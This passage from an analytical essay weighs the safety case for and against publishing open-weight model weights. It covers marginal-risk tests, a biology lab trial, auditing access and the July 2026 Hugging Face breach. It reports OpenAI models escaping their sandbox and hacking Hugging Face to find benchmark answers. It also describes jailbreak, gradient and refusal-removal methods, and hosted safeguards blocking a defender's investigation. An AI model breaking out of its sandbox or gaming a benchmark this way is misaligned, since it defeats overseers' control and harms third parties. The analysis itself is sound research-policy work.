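Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this assessment relied on a changing baseline and an internal framework, and had no external oversight. The model card supports the first objection. When the study began, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI found both competitive with the tuned gpt-oss on biology. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because two other companies had released open-weight models.

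The complaint about oversight is only partly fair. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. But OpenAI picked the reviewers and made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

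In its study, OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But it also used small training sets and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The comparison with o3 has a more basic problem, because for biology OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a skilled attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. If the public version's safeguards stopped most attackers, a slightly weaker model with removable safeguards could still add a lot of harm, as in the lower rows of the first table. Other open-weight models are a better comparison, because users can remove their safeguards too.

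The reassuring conclusion applies to one model at one time. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that the hacking abilities of every model it had tested were well below High. Thirteen months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the level above High. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Novices in a laboratory

Most of OpenAI's biology tests consisted of written questions, but making a virus also takes manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and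 OpenAI. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

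Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to complete more steps of each task, even when they did not finish it.

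Models were least useful for assembling DNA, because their answers often included wrong sequences and the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them least.

The trial does not prove that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate to a quarter to increasing it 2.6 times. The most likely reading is that models help modestly. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, their best estimate was that models raise the chance of success on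 a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, an area where the participants' models did poorly. People are also getting better at using models. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result could also overstate the danger in one respect, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the tasks into a single project.

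The result may be a better guide to open-weight models than to the newest hosted ones. Participants used the models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, much as someone running a private copy would. If open-weight models trail hosted ones in biology by less than a year, as they do on general benchmarks, the best of them roughly matched the trial's models by mid-2026. But OpenAI's imagined attacker would have had a model fine-tuned for biology, which the participants lacked.

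### How far open-weight models trail

The capability gap is how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, measured in time. Evaluators run an open-weight model on a set of tasks, find the first hosted model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about seven months before GLM-5.2 came out, so that was the gap on this task.

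Estimates of the gap vary with the date and the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Zhang cites an earlier estimate of six months to a year by the research institute Epoch AI. By May 2026, that estimate had fallen to about four months. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

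An open-weight model released soon after a hosted model can still be much less capable. In CAISI's test on Chrome, GLM-5.2 reached little more than a third as many milestones as Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had announced Mythos only about two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. When hosted models improve in sudden jumps, the lag in months is a poor measure of what attackers with open weights cannot yet do.

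Government evaluations like these supply some of the numbers for the formula. AISI and CAISI do not sell models, and they ran open-weight and hosted models on the same tasks. The scores measure ability, so somebody still has to estimate how often a hosted model's safeguards would stop a real attacker. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 when anyone could already download the weights, so the results came too late to influence that release, but they can inform decisions about later models.

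When open-weight models lag behind restricted ones, defenders temporarily have better tools than anyone who relies on open weights. Project Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for about four months when Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its similar abilities. During those months, software companies had to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get customers to install it. Large companies can often install fixes that quickly, but many hospitals and small firms cannot.

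Hosted models can also give early warning of abuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers study how people abuse comparable hosted models, because the same abuse is likely to appear later on downloaded copies, where nobody can observe it. A few months' warning is much less useful against biological threats. Governments could require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, but laws and screening systems usually take years to set up.

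Tse and colleagues also use the gap to decide how much testing a release needs. They want the most intensive tests and outside audits for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but the closed models used for comparison keep improving. A model a year behind the frontier in 2027 could be more dangerous than the frontier model of 2026 and would still qualify for the lighter checks.

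### When small increases add up

If ten developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the risk by 5% over the level before it, the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each release still looks acceptable when compared with the previous model. The tenth release adds about 55% more risk than the first because its 5% applies to a larger total.

OpenAI's researchers gave much the same warning about their own study, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single large step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls it "bad risk management policy" to judge an open-weight release by comparison with earlier ones, which developers cannot withdraw.

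The usual remedy is to compare every new model with the same starting point, such as what people could do with the internet but no AI, or with the models available on a chosen date. Regulators or developers could then limit the total increase. In the example, the first four releases would bring the increase to about 22%, and the fifth would bring it to 28%, which would exceed a limit of 25%.

Refusing the fifth release might not prevent anything. If an equally capable open model is already available, or a rival is about to publish one, attackers will have that level of help anyway, and the developer gives up the benefits of releasing its model without making the world safer. A single developer deciding alone is therefore right to compare its model with what is already available. This comparison fails as a rule for all developers together, because each can point to the others' releases. A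 fixed limit would work only if most of the companies able to build such models followed it, including those in other countries.

A fixed starting point also becomes less realistic over time. Defences change, so a model that could have broken into many systems in 2025 may find few of the same flaws a year later. People without access to AI are becoming hard to find even for an experiment. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines for their internet group, and four of its 76 members still reported using AI tools.

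Tse and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers keep comparing each release with existing models but also periodically review whether the overall rise in abilities calls for a stricter threshold. This would at least make that rise visible. But developers would do the review themselves, and they have little reason to count their rivals' past releases against their own next one.

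## The safety argument for publishing weights

A provider that keeps its weights private decides who may examine the model and who may use it for defence. Supporters of open weights think this leaves everyone less safe. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Amazon, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies signed in July, suggests that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

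The letter and similar texts combine four arguments: outsiders find faults that the developer misses; research on a model's internals requires the weights; defenders need capable models that no provider can block; and dependence on a few closed providers creates single points of failure and gives those companies too much power. Each argument needs its own evidence, and they do not all apply to the same models. For example, a small open-weight model from 2025 is good enough for a lot of research but would be little help against a modern attack.

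### What testers can do with the weights

Only the developer of a closed model can examine its inner workings, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that this makes open systems easier to evaluate. But anyone with an account can test how a closed model behaves, and outsiders find many faults without the weights, as FAR.AI did with its jailbreaks of Gemini and Grok.

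*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "black-box access" when testers choose a model's inputs and see only its outputs. Testers with white-box access also have the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. They can calculate gradients too, which show how a small change in any weight or activation would affect the result.

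| Method | What the tester does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets and manual attacks | Sends questions and reads the answers | Black-box access |
| Gradient-based attacks | Calculates which change to an input would do most to break the safeguards | Gradients |
| Latent-space attacks | Changes the activations directly to see whether harmful behaviour appears | Weights and activations |
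| Interpretability | Looks for the numbers that represent a particular concept or cause a behaviour | Weights and activations |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities come back | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Data audit | Searches the training data for illegal or biased material | The data, which most open-weight developers withhold |

A black-box tester can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but cannot prove that there are none, however many harmless answers the model gives. A tester who gets a refusal may not know whether the model or a filter produced it. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation often does not match the process that produced the answer.

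Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Through an API, the auditor can only compare answers, but access to the weights also lets them train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably does not represent the user's politics. That failure is better evidence that the model treats both groups alike than any number of similar answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that researchers do not yet know how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

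Work on open-weight models can also expose faults in hosted ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began with work on open-weight models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to compute an attack that also worked on the hosted models. The providers learned of a weakness they could repair, but criminals could have used the same method, so the example supports arguments both for and against publishing weights.

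### A study of a model's internals

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows the limits of studying a model through an API. In early 2025, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers could discover this through the fine-tuning API, but they could not see what had changed inside GPT-4o.

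In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 14 billion weights, on bad medical advice. To make the change easy to study, they left the original weights alone and trained only nine very small additions, called adapters. The altered model also gave harmful answers on other subjects.

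They then recorded its activations, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations at some point in the calculation, the harmful component can be removed like this:

h(new) = h − (h · v) v

When the researchers did this while the model was running, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared. The same direction also worked on versions they had trained on other kinds of bad advice, and on versions with larger additions. Different harmful training sets had therefore changed the model in much the same way. Of the nine adapters, six contributed to harmful answers in general and two mainly to bad medical advice.

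An ordinary API returns text, so an outsider could not have run this experiment on GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers did comparable work on GPT-4o the same year because they had its weights. Publishing weights therefore matters mostly to universities and small institutes, which can study a downloaded model without the developer's permission and publish findings the developer dislikes.

This is a stronger argument for publishing some capable models than for publishing every frontier model. Qwen2.5-14B was far from the frontier when Soligo and colleagues used it, and few laboratories could run such an experiment on a model as large as Kimi K3. But a finding about a small model may not hold for a much larger one. People with harmful aims can also use the method. Other researchers had used nearly the same calculation in 2024 to remove the refusals of 13 open-weight chat models.

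### Deeper access without publication

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it lets auditors test the system people use, works on any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper doesn't settle when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Google went further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

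Casper and colleagues do not conclude that developers should publish their weights. They describe several ways to give auditors deeper access while the weights stay on the company's servers:

- **Research APIs.** Auditors send programs that run on the model, inspect its activations or fine-tune it, and receive only the results. They could first develop these programs on a mock version of the model.
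- **Visits.** Auditors work with the weights in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 experts from about 80 countries.
- **Legal duties.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

A research API needs careful design, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Visits mostly avoid this problem but are more expensive. Either would have been enough for an experiment like the one on Qwen.

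Outside investigators have already worked inside a frontier developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. Breached.company (2026) reports that both organisations worked on site without payment. But this happened after a serious incident, and OpenAI chose the investigators. Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise.

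Deeper access is therefore a good answer to the claim that auditors need published weights. It is a weaker answer to the argument about outside scrutiny. Soligo and colleagues didn't need anyone's approval for their project, but a company that grants deeper access can admit only a few auditors and may not pick the most critical ones.

### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter's comparison of open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet, is only partly convincing. The letter cites that software as evidence that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity".

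Programmers can read source code, so if a program fails to check the length of an input, someone can point to the faulty line and explain the error. But someone has to look. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, the open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. A model's weights are harder to inspect because they are billions or trillions of numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own. Soligo and colleagues needed a series of experiments to trace one fault that they had put in a model themselves.

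Models are also harder to repair than software. Software volunteers can each correct a few lines, and others can review and test every change. No established method exists for combining thousands of small corrections to a model's weights. A developer normally has to train the model further, which may affect behaviour unrelated to the fault.

Publishing a better model does not fix a fault that some users want to keep. New versions do not reach existing copies, and a criminal who uses a model because it helps with extortion has no reason to install a version that refuses. Old copies of software also remain vulnerable until someone updates them, but a hospital with an old copy of OpenSSL wants the repair.

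The comparison works much better for faults that users want fixed, such as a model writing insecure code or leaking passwords. It also works for the programs around a model, such as the code that runs it, which people can read like any other software. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that companies can probe an open model for hidden triggers or propaganda before building it into a product. They can search more thoroughly than they could through an API, but current methods can't guarantee that they will find everything.

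### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, contains the best-known evidence that defenders need open weights. The company hosts open-weight models and datasets for other people. In an attack carried out entirely by an autonomous AI system, a malicious uploaded dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing uploads. This let the system run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, steal credentials and move into several internal clusters.

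Hugging Face's automatic monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs. It was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

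The team switched to GLM-5.2, running it on its own servers, and used it to put together a timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, and thought it could have been either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

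Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had reduced their cybersecurity refusals and was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. That model's weights were private and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards, so it was neither of the two kinds of attacker that Hugging Face had suspected.

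Some accounts make the case sound stronger than it is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 both to detect the breach and to respond to it, but the disclosure mentions the model only for the later analysis. The hosted models also did not refuse all of the work. In a later post quoted by Brookings, Hugging Face says that Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part" of it.

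Hugging Face's business is built on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has long opposed restrictions on them. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Willison (2026), who has less at stake, reaches a similar view in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He thinks restrictions on the best hosted models may be making software less secure.

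The incident is good evidence that a capable open-weight model can help a defender, but much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 could analyse the log despite trailing the best hosted models by months. Understanding an attack that has already happened may require less ability than carrying one out.

### Would verified access have been enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that relaxed their safeguards for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists malware analysis and reverse engineering among the permitted uses, which is close to what Hugging Face needed. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

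If Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, it would probably have met far fewer refusals. It might even have got access during the incident. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved about three hours after they were blocked. But this is one anecdote, the researcher had a public record of security work, and three hours is a long time while an attacker is moving through a company's servers.

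The company would have had fewer models to choose from. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* shows that in July Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* says that Fable 5 was excluded and that approved users still reported some blocks. PromptArmor sells security products, but Anthropic's page supports the claim about Fable 5. Anthropic has since extended the programme to its Mythos models, so a company in the same position today would have more models to choose from if it had applied in time.

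With verified access, Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to the model's provider. The log contained stolen credentials, and Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on Fable 5. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for the investigation, it would have sent its evidence to the company that had caused the incident, before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible.

Publishing weights is one way to solve this problem, though a provider could also install its model on a customer's own machines. Google already sells Gemini for isolated servers in customers' data centres. The customer keeps its data, but Google still sets the terms and safeguards.

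Rob Lee, who co-wrote a report on the incident for security managers, argues on the SANS Institute's site that an exception process is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. That is sound advice for a large company, but many smaller ones cannot afford the hardware to run a model like GLM-5.2. They would have to send their logs to a commercial host, so they could choose among providers but could not keep the data in-house.

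### Attack and defence

Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model, but attackers can download the same model. The July letter argues that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is particularly worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

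Both may be right, since the letter mainly discusses cybersecurity. Defence involves very different steps in the two fields, as a comparison with Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows.

| Step | Repairing a software flaw | Making a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the threat | The maker can search its own code before anyone attacks | Doctors usually learn of a new virus when people fall ill |
| Designing a remedy | Often hours or days | About two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 |
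| Testing | Mostly automatic, often within hours | Nine months from the first volunteer to emergency approval in December 2020 |
| Production | Copying a file | Factories, raw materials and quality checks for every batch |
| Delivery | Automatic for some systems, months or years for others | An injection for each person; all American adults became eligible in April 2021 |
| Afterwards | An updated system no longer has the flaw | Protection fades and the virus changes |

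AI can speed up every step in the software column except perhaps delivery. In the OpenAI incident, for example, the company and the maker of the faulty isolation program were still working on a repair on 21 July. A week later, according to Willison, the release notes for a new version listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Companies that run the program still had to install the new version themselves.

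Getting repairs installed is the weak point, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 reported flaws into working attacks, about 17%, and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Most of the other systems produced fewer than 15. As open-weight models improve at this, companies will have less time to install a repair before someone exploits the flaw. Defenders can use the same models to find more flaws, but that doesn't ensure that a small clinic will install the repairs.

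The vaccine column supports Amodei's point about time. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so a better model could have saved at most two days at that step. The trials, production and delivery took well over a year. Models may help there too, for example by choosing candidates less likely to fail a trial, but they cannot shorten the weeks doctors must wait to see whether a volunteer stays healthy.

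However, a slow defence is only a problem if the attack is quick. Novices with the leading models of mid-2025 were no better at completing the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Biological defence also includes measures other than vaccines, such as DNA manufacturers refusing suspicious orders and cities testing sewage for new viruses. AI Frontiers stresses such controls outside the model. They do not depend on whether defenders can download frontier weights, so open weights offer biological defenders fairly little in return for the added risk.

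Different evidence would settle each dispute. For software, researchers could measure how long attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw and how long hospitals and small firms take to install the fix. If publishing a capable open-weight model shortened the time to exploit much more than the time to fix, attackers would be gaining an advantage. A controlled experiment could give an attacker and an active defender the same model on the same simulated network, which AISI's tests do not yet do. Researchers could also count how many fixes come from teams that had to rely on open weights. Project Glasswing's partners worked with a restricted model, so their success is weak evidence about whether defenders need open ones.

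Measuring how much models help biological attackers will take more laboratory trials, using current models and versions fine-tuned to help as much as possible. Measuring the benefit to defenders will take estimates of how much time models save in vaccine trials, production and delivery. Nobody can test the full attack, and real attempts are too rare to yield useful statistics, so some of the dispute will remain a matter of judgement. The pre-release tests Amodei wants can show how much a model would help an attacker, but the speed of vaccine production has to be measured separately.

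### Dependence on a few providers

The last argument is that it is risky for many people to depend on the same few companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models is now also a source of advantage in cybersecurity. If a provider has an outage, changes its rules or loses permission to operate, all of its customers may lose their defences at once.

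In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards, according to Forlini. The government could not have stopped defenders from using open weights they had already downloaded. Security Point Break's *Anthropic asked Washington to regulate AI, then lost its models* (2026) says that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned it would not get access to Mythos and began to consider open-weight alternatives. The block is well documented, but the account of ENISA's plans comes from a blog and needs some caution.

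A second closed provider is a sensible precaution against an outage, but it is less useful against blocked requests when the providers have similar safeguards. Hugging Face's disclosure attributes the blocked requests to the safeguards of several providers, although the later post names only Anthropic's models. An open-weight model fails in different ways, so it is worth keeping one in reserve even if it is weaker.

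But open weights can also be a single point of failure, because products built on the same model share its flaws. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and fewer publish one. The American company Hugging Face ended up relying on a single laboratory in Beijing. GLM-5.2 will keep working if Z.ai stops publishing, but it will slowly fall behind what attackers use. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that after the incident, Nvidia brought together more than 40 companies and other organisations in an alliance to develop open security tools. Nvidia also sells the chips that many of them would run such tools on.

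Concentration of power is a broader worry. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent the tools they depend on from a few companies. Brookings raises the concern that those companies could also shape the rules in their favour and keep competitors out. Either outcome would be a safety problem if it left nobody able to check or resist a company that misused a very capable model.

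Open weights reduce this power by letting many companies host and adapt a model, so no single provider can set the terms for everyone. But they do not spread the ability to train the next model. AI Frontiers described a pattern in 2025 in which American developers publish models behind the frontier and keep their best ones private. As long as they do this, the owners of the strongest models keep a lead of several months, which may be enough to matter in a conflict over security or political control.

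Amodei worries most about the power of governments. He fears that an authoritarian state could build stronger models than its rivals and use them for military dominance or repression, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. Citizens of such a country might still benefit from a capable open-weight model that the state cannot switch off, although the state's agencies could download it too.

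## Who gets access, at what price, and who can take it away

A person whose government blocks a hosted model can go on using an open-weight one, provided they have already downloaded it and own a machine that can run it. "Access" to a language model therefore covers several questions:

- Who may use the model?
- What does it cost?
- What may people do with it?
- Who sees the data they put into it?
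- How long does access last?

Publishing the weights changes all of the answers, some of them less than the word "open" suggests.

### Who may use a model

The provider of a hosted model decides whom to serve. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a list of supported countries, and none of the lists includes mainland China or Russia. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore is excluded even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

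These rules are easier to enforce against honest customers than dishonest ones. Anthropic closed the accounts of toxin researchers who had evaded its regional restrictions, but they had probably used Claude for months by then. A Singapore subsidiary that truthfully reports an owner in a restricted region never gets an account.

Nobody needs an account to run downloaded weights. Kimi K3's model card links to both Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, so people who can't reach one can try the other. But a licence can still exclude people. Meta's Llama 4 licence gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that others have built with the model. European hobbyists can still easily download Llama 4, but a European bank with a legal department will probably choose another model.

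### Prices and a monthly bill

Most people who pay for Claude or Gemini have a subscription. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Google's comparable plan at $19.99. A subscription buys an allowance, and the provider decides which models it covers. For one week in July 2026, for example, most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After that, they had to buy credits to keep using it.

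Developers pay one price for each token they send (input) and a higher price for each token the model writes (output). The table applies these prices to a small software company that sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million. The Claude prices are from Anthropic's *Pricing* in November 2026. The Gemini prices are from Google's August 2026 list, before Gemini 4 came out. The price for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from Google, is from the tracker LMMarketCap.

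| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $440 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $400 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $150 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $20 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | $0.12 | $0.37 | $19.40 |

(Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also costs more above 200,000.)

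Fable 5.2 costs about 80 times as much as Gemma 4 31B, but Haiku 5.5, which nobody can download, costs about the same as Gemma. So most of the difference between the top and bottom rows seems to come from model size and quality. Open weights also affect prices, because any company may host a model like Gemma, and a host that charges too much will lose customers to the others. Anthropic alone sets the price of Haiku, though it has to compete with other cheap models.

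The bill is only a rough guide. Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some write much longer reasoning before they answer. Large discounts are also available. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, which would cut the Fable bill to $800, and much less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions. If 80 million of the 100 million input tokens were repeats, the bill would be roughly $1,000.

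A provider can change its prices. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027, which would raise the company's bill from $150 to $300. But over a longer period, prices have mostly fallen. Claude Opus 4 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as the newer and more capable Opus 5.5.

### What it takes to run a free download

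In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank calls open-weight models "a free input" for companies that build AI products. The download is free, but the company still needs a machine to run the model, and machines that can run the largest models are very expensive.

Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would need twelve Nvidia H200 chips to hold it, at 141 gigabytes of memory each. At exactly four bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and just fit on ten. But in MXFP4, the four-bit format that Moonshot AI and NVIDIA both give for K3, every block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Developers usually also keep some parts of a model in a more precise format, which adds to the size.

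The chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing. Servers usually come with eight H200s, so a company would need two servers. Alternatively, it could buy newer chips, such as Nvidia's B300, which has about twice the memory.

A company can shrink the file instead. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is an altered copy that stores most weights in about 2.5 bits each. It takes up roughly 875 gigabytes and would fit on a single server with eight H200s. Rounding weights this coarsely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. The copy's makers ask for donations because even storing files this large is expensive.

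Suppose an H200 rents for $3 an hour. The two servers, running all month, would then cost:

16 chips × 730 hours × $3 = $35,040

The software company in the table would pay this server rental cost to process the 120 million tokens that cost it $1,600 on Fable 5.2. Renting would become cheaper than Anthropic's list price only if the company processed about 22 times as much text.

Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, takes up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one H200, which would cost $2,190 a month at the same rental rate. A four-bit version takes up less than 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. In November 2026, Willison (2026) ran a model of similar size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. Someone who already owns such a machine pays only for electricity and can use the model without an internet connection.

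But $2,190 is still more than a hundred times the $19.40 that a host would charge for the same work. The software company would pay for every hour of the month, but its requests would keep the chip busy for only a small part of it. A host fills the idle hours with other customers' requests. It also processes many requests at once, so the chip reads the weights from memory once per batch instead of once per request. This is why most people use a host even for open-weight models. Running a private copy makes financial sense for a company with heavy, steady use, and some organisations will pay extra to keep their data in-house.

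### How many people use open-weight models

Download counts are the easiest measure of use to find and probably the worst. Many of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads likely come from automated systems fetching the same file again. Download counts also exclude everyone who uses a model through a hosting service.

Share of use is a better measure, but it depends on whose use is counted. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. A survey that year by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found that open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models and switch easily, while large companies tend to contract directly with a provider. Both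 figures also predate GLM-5.2 and K3.

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a more recent Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the following year. Such plans don't always lead to purchases. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports that demand for K3 surged within 48 hours, though some of this must have been people trying it once.

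Cybernews also reports that Revolut, a digital bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90%, but that figure does not show whether the engineers got as much done. Revolut might also have saved about as much with a cheaper hosted model, since moving from Fable 5.2 to Gemini 3.7 Flash cuts the bill by 91% in the table above.

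Other companies have made similar changes for particular products. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones, and Frank reports that the AI assistant Lindy moved from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Frank argues for open models in the essay, and so had no reason to look for companies that switched back.

### What people may do with a model

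Providers of hosted models set usage policies and can also decide what the customer gets for each request. When Moonshot AI compared K3 with Claude Fable 5 on a test of long programming tasks, Fable's safeguards rerouted 35% of the tasks to an older model. Moonshot AI reported that this put Fable at a disadvantage in the comparison, even though it sells a rival product.

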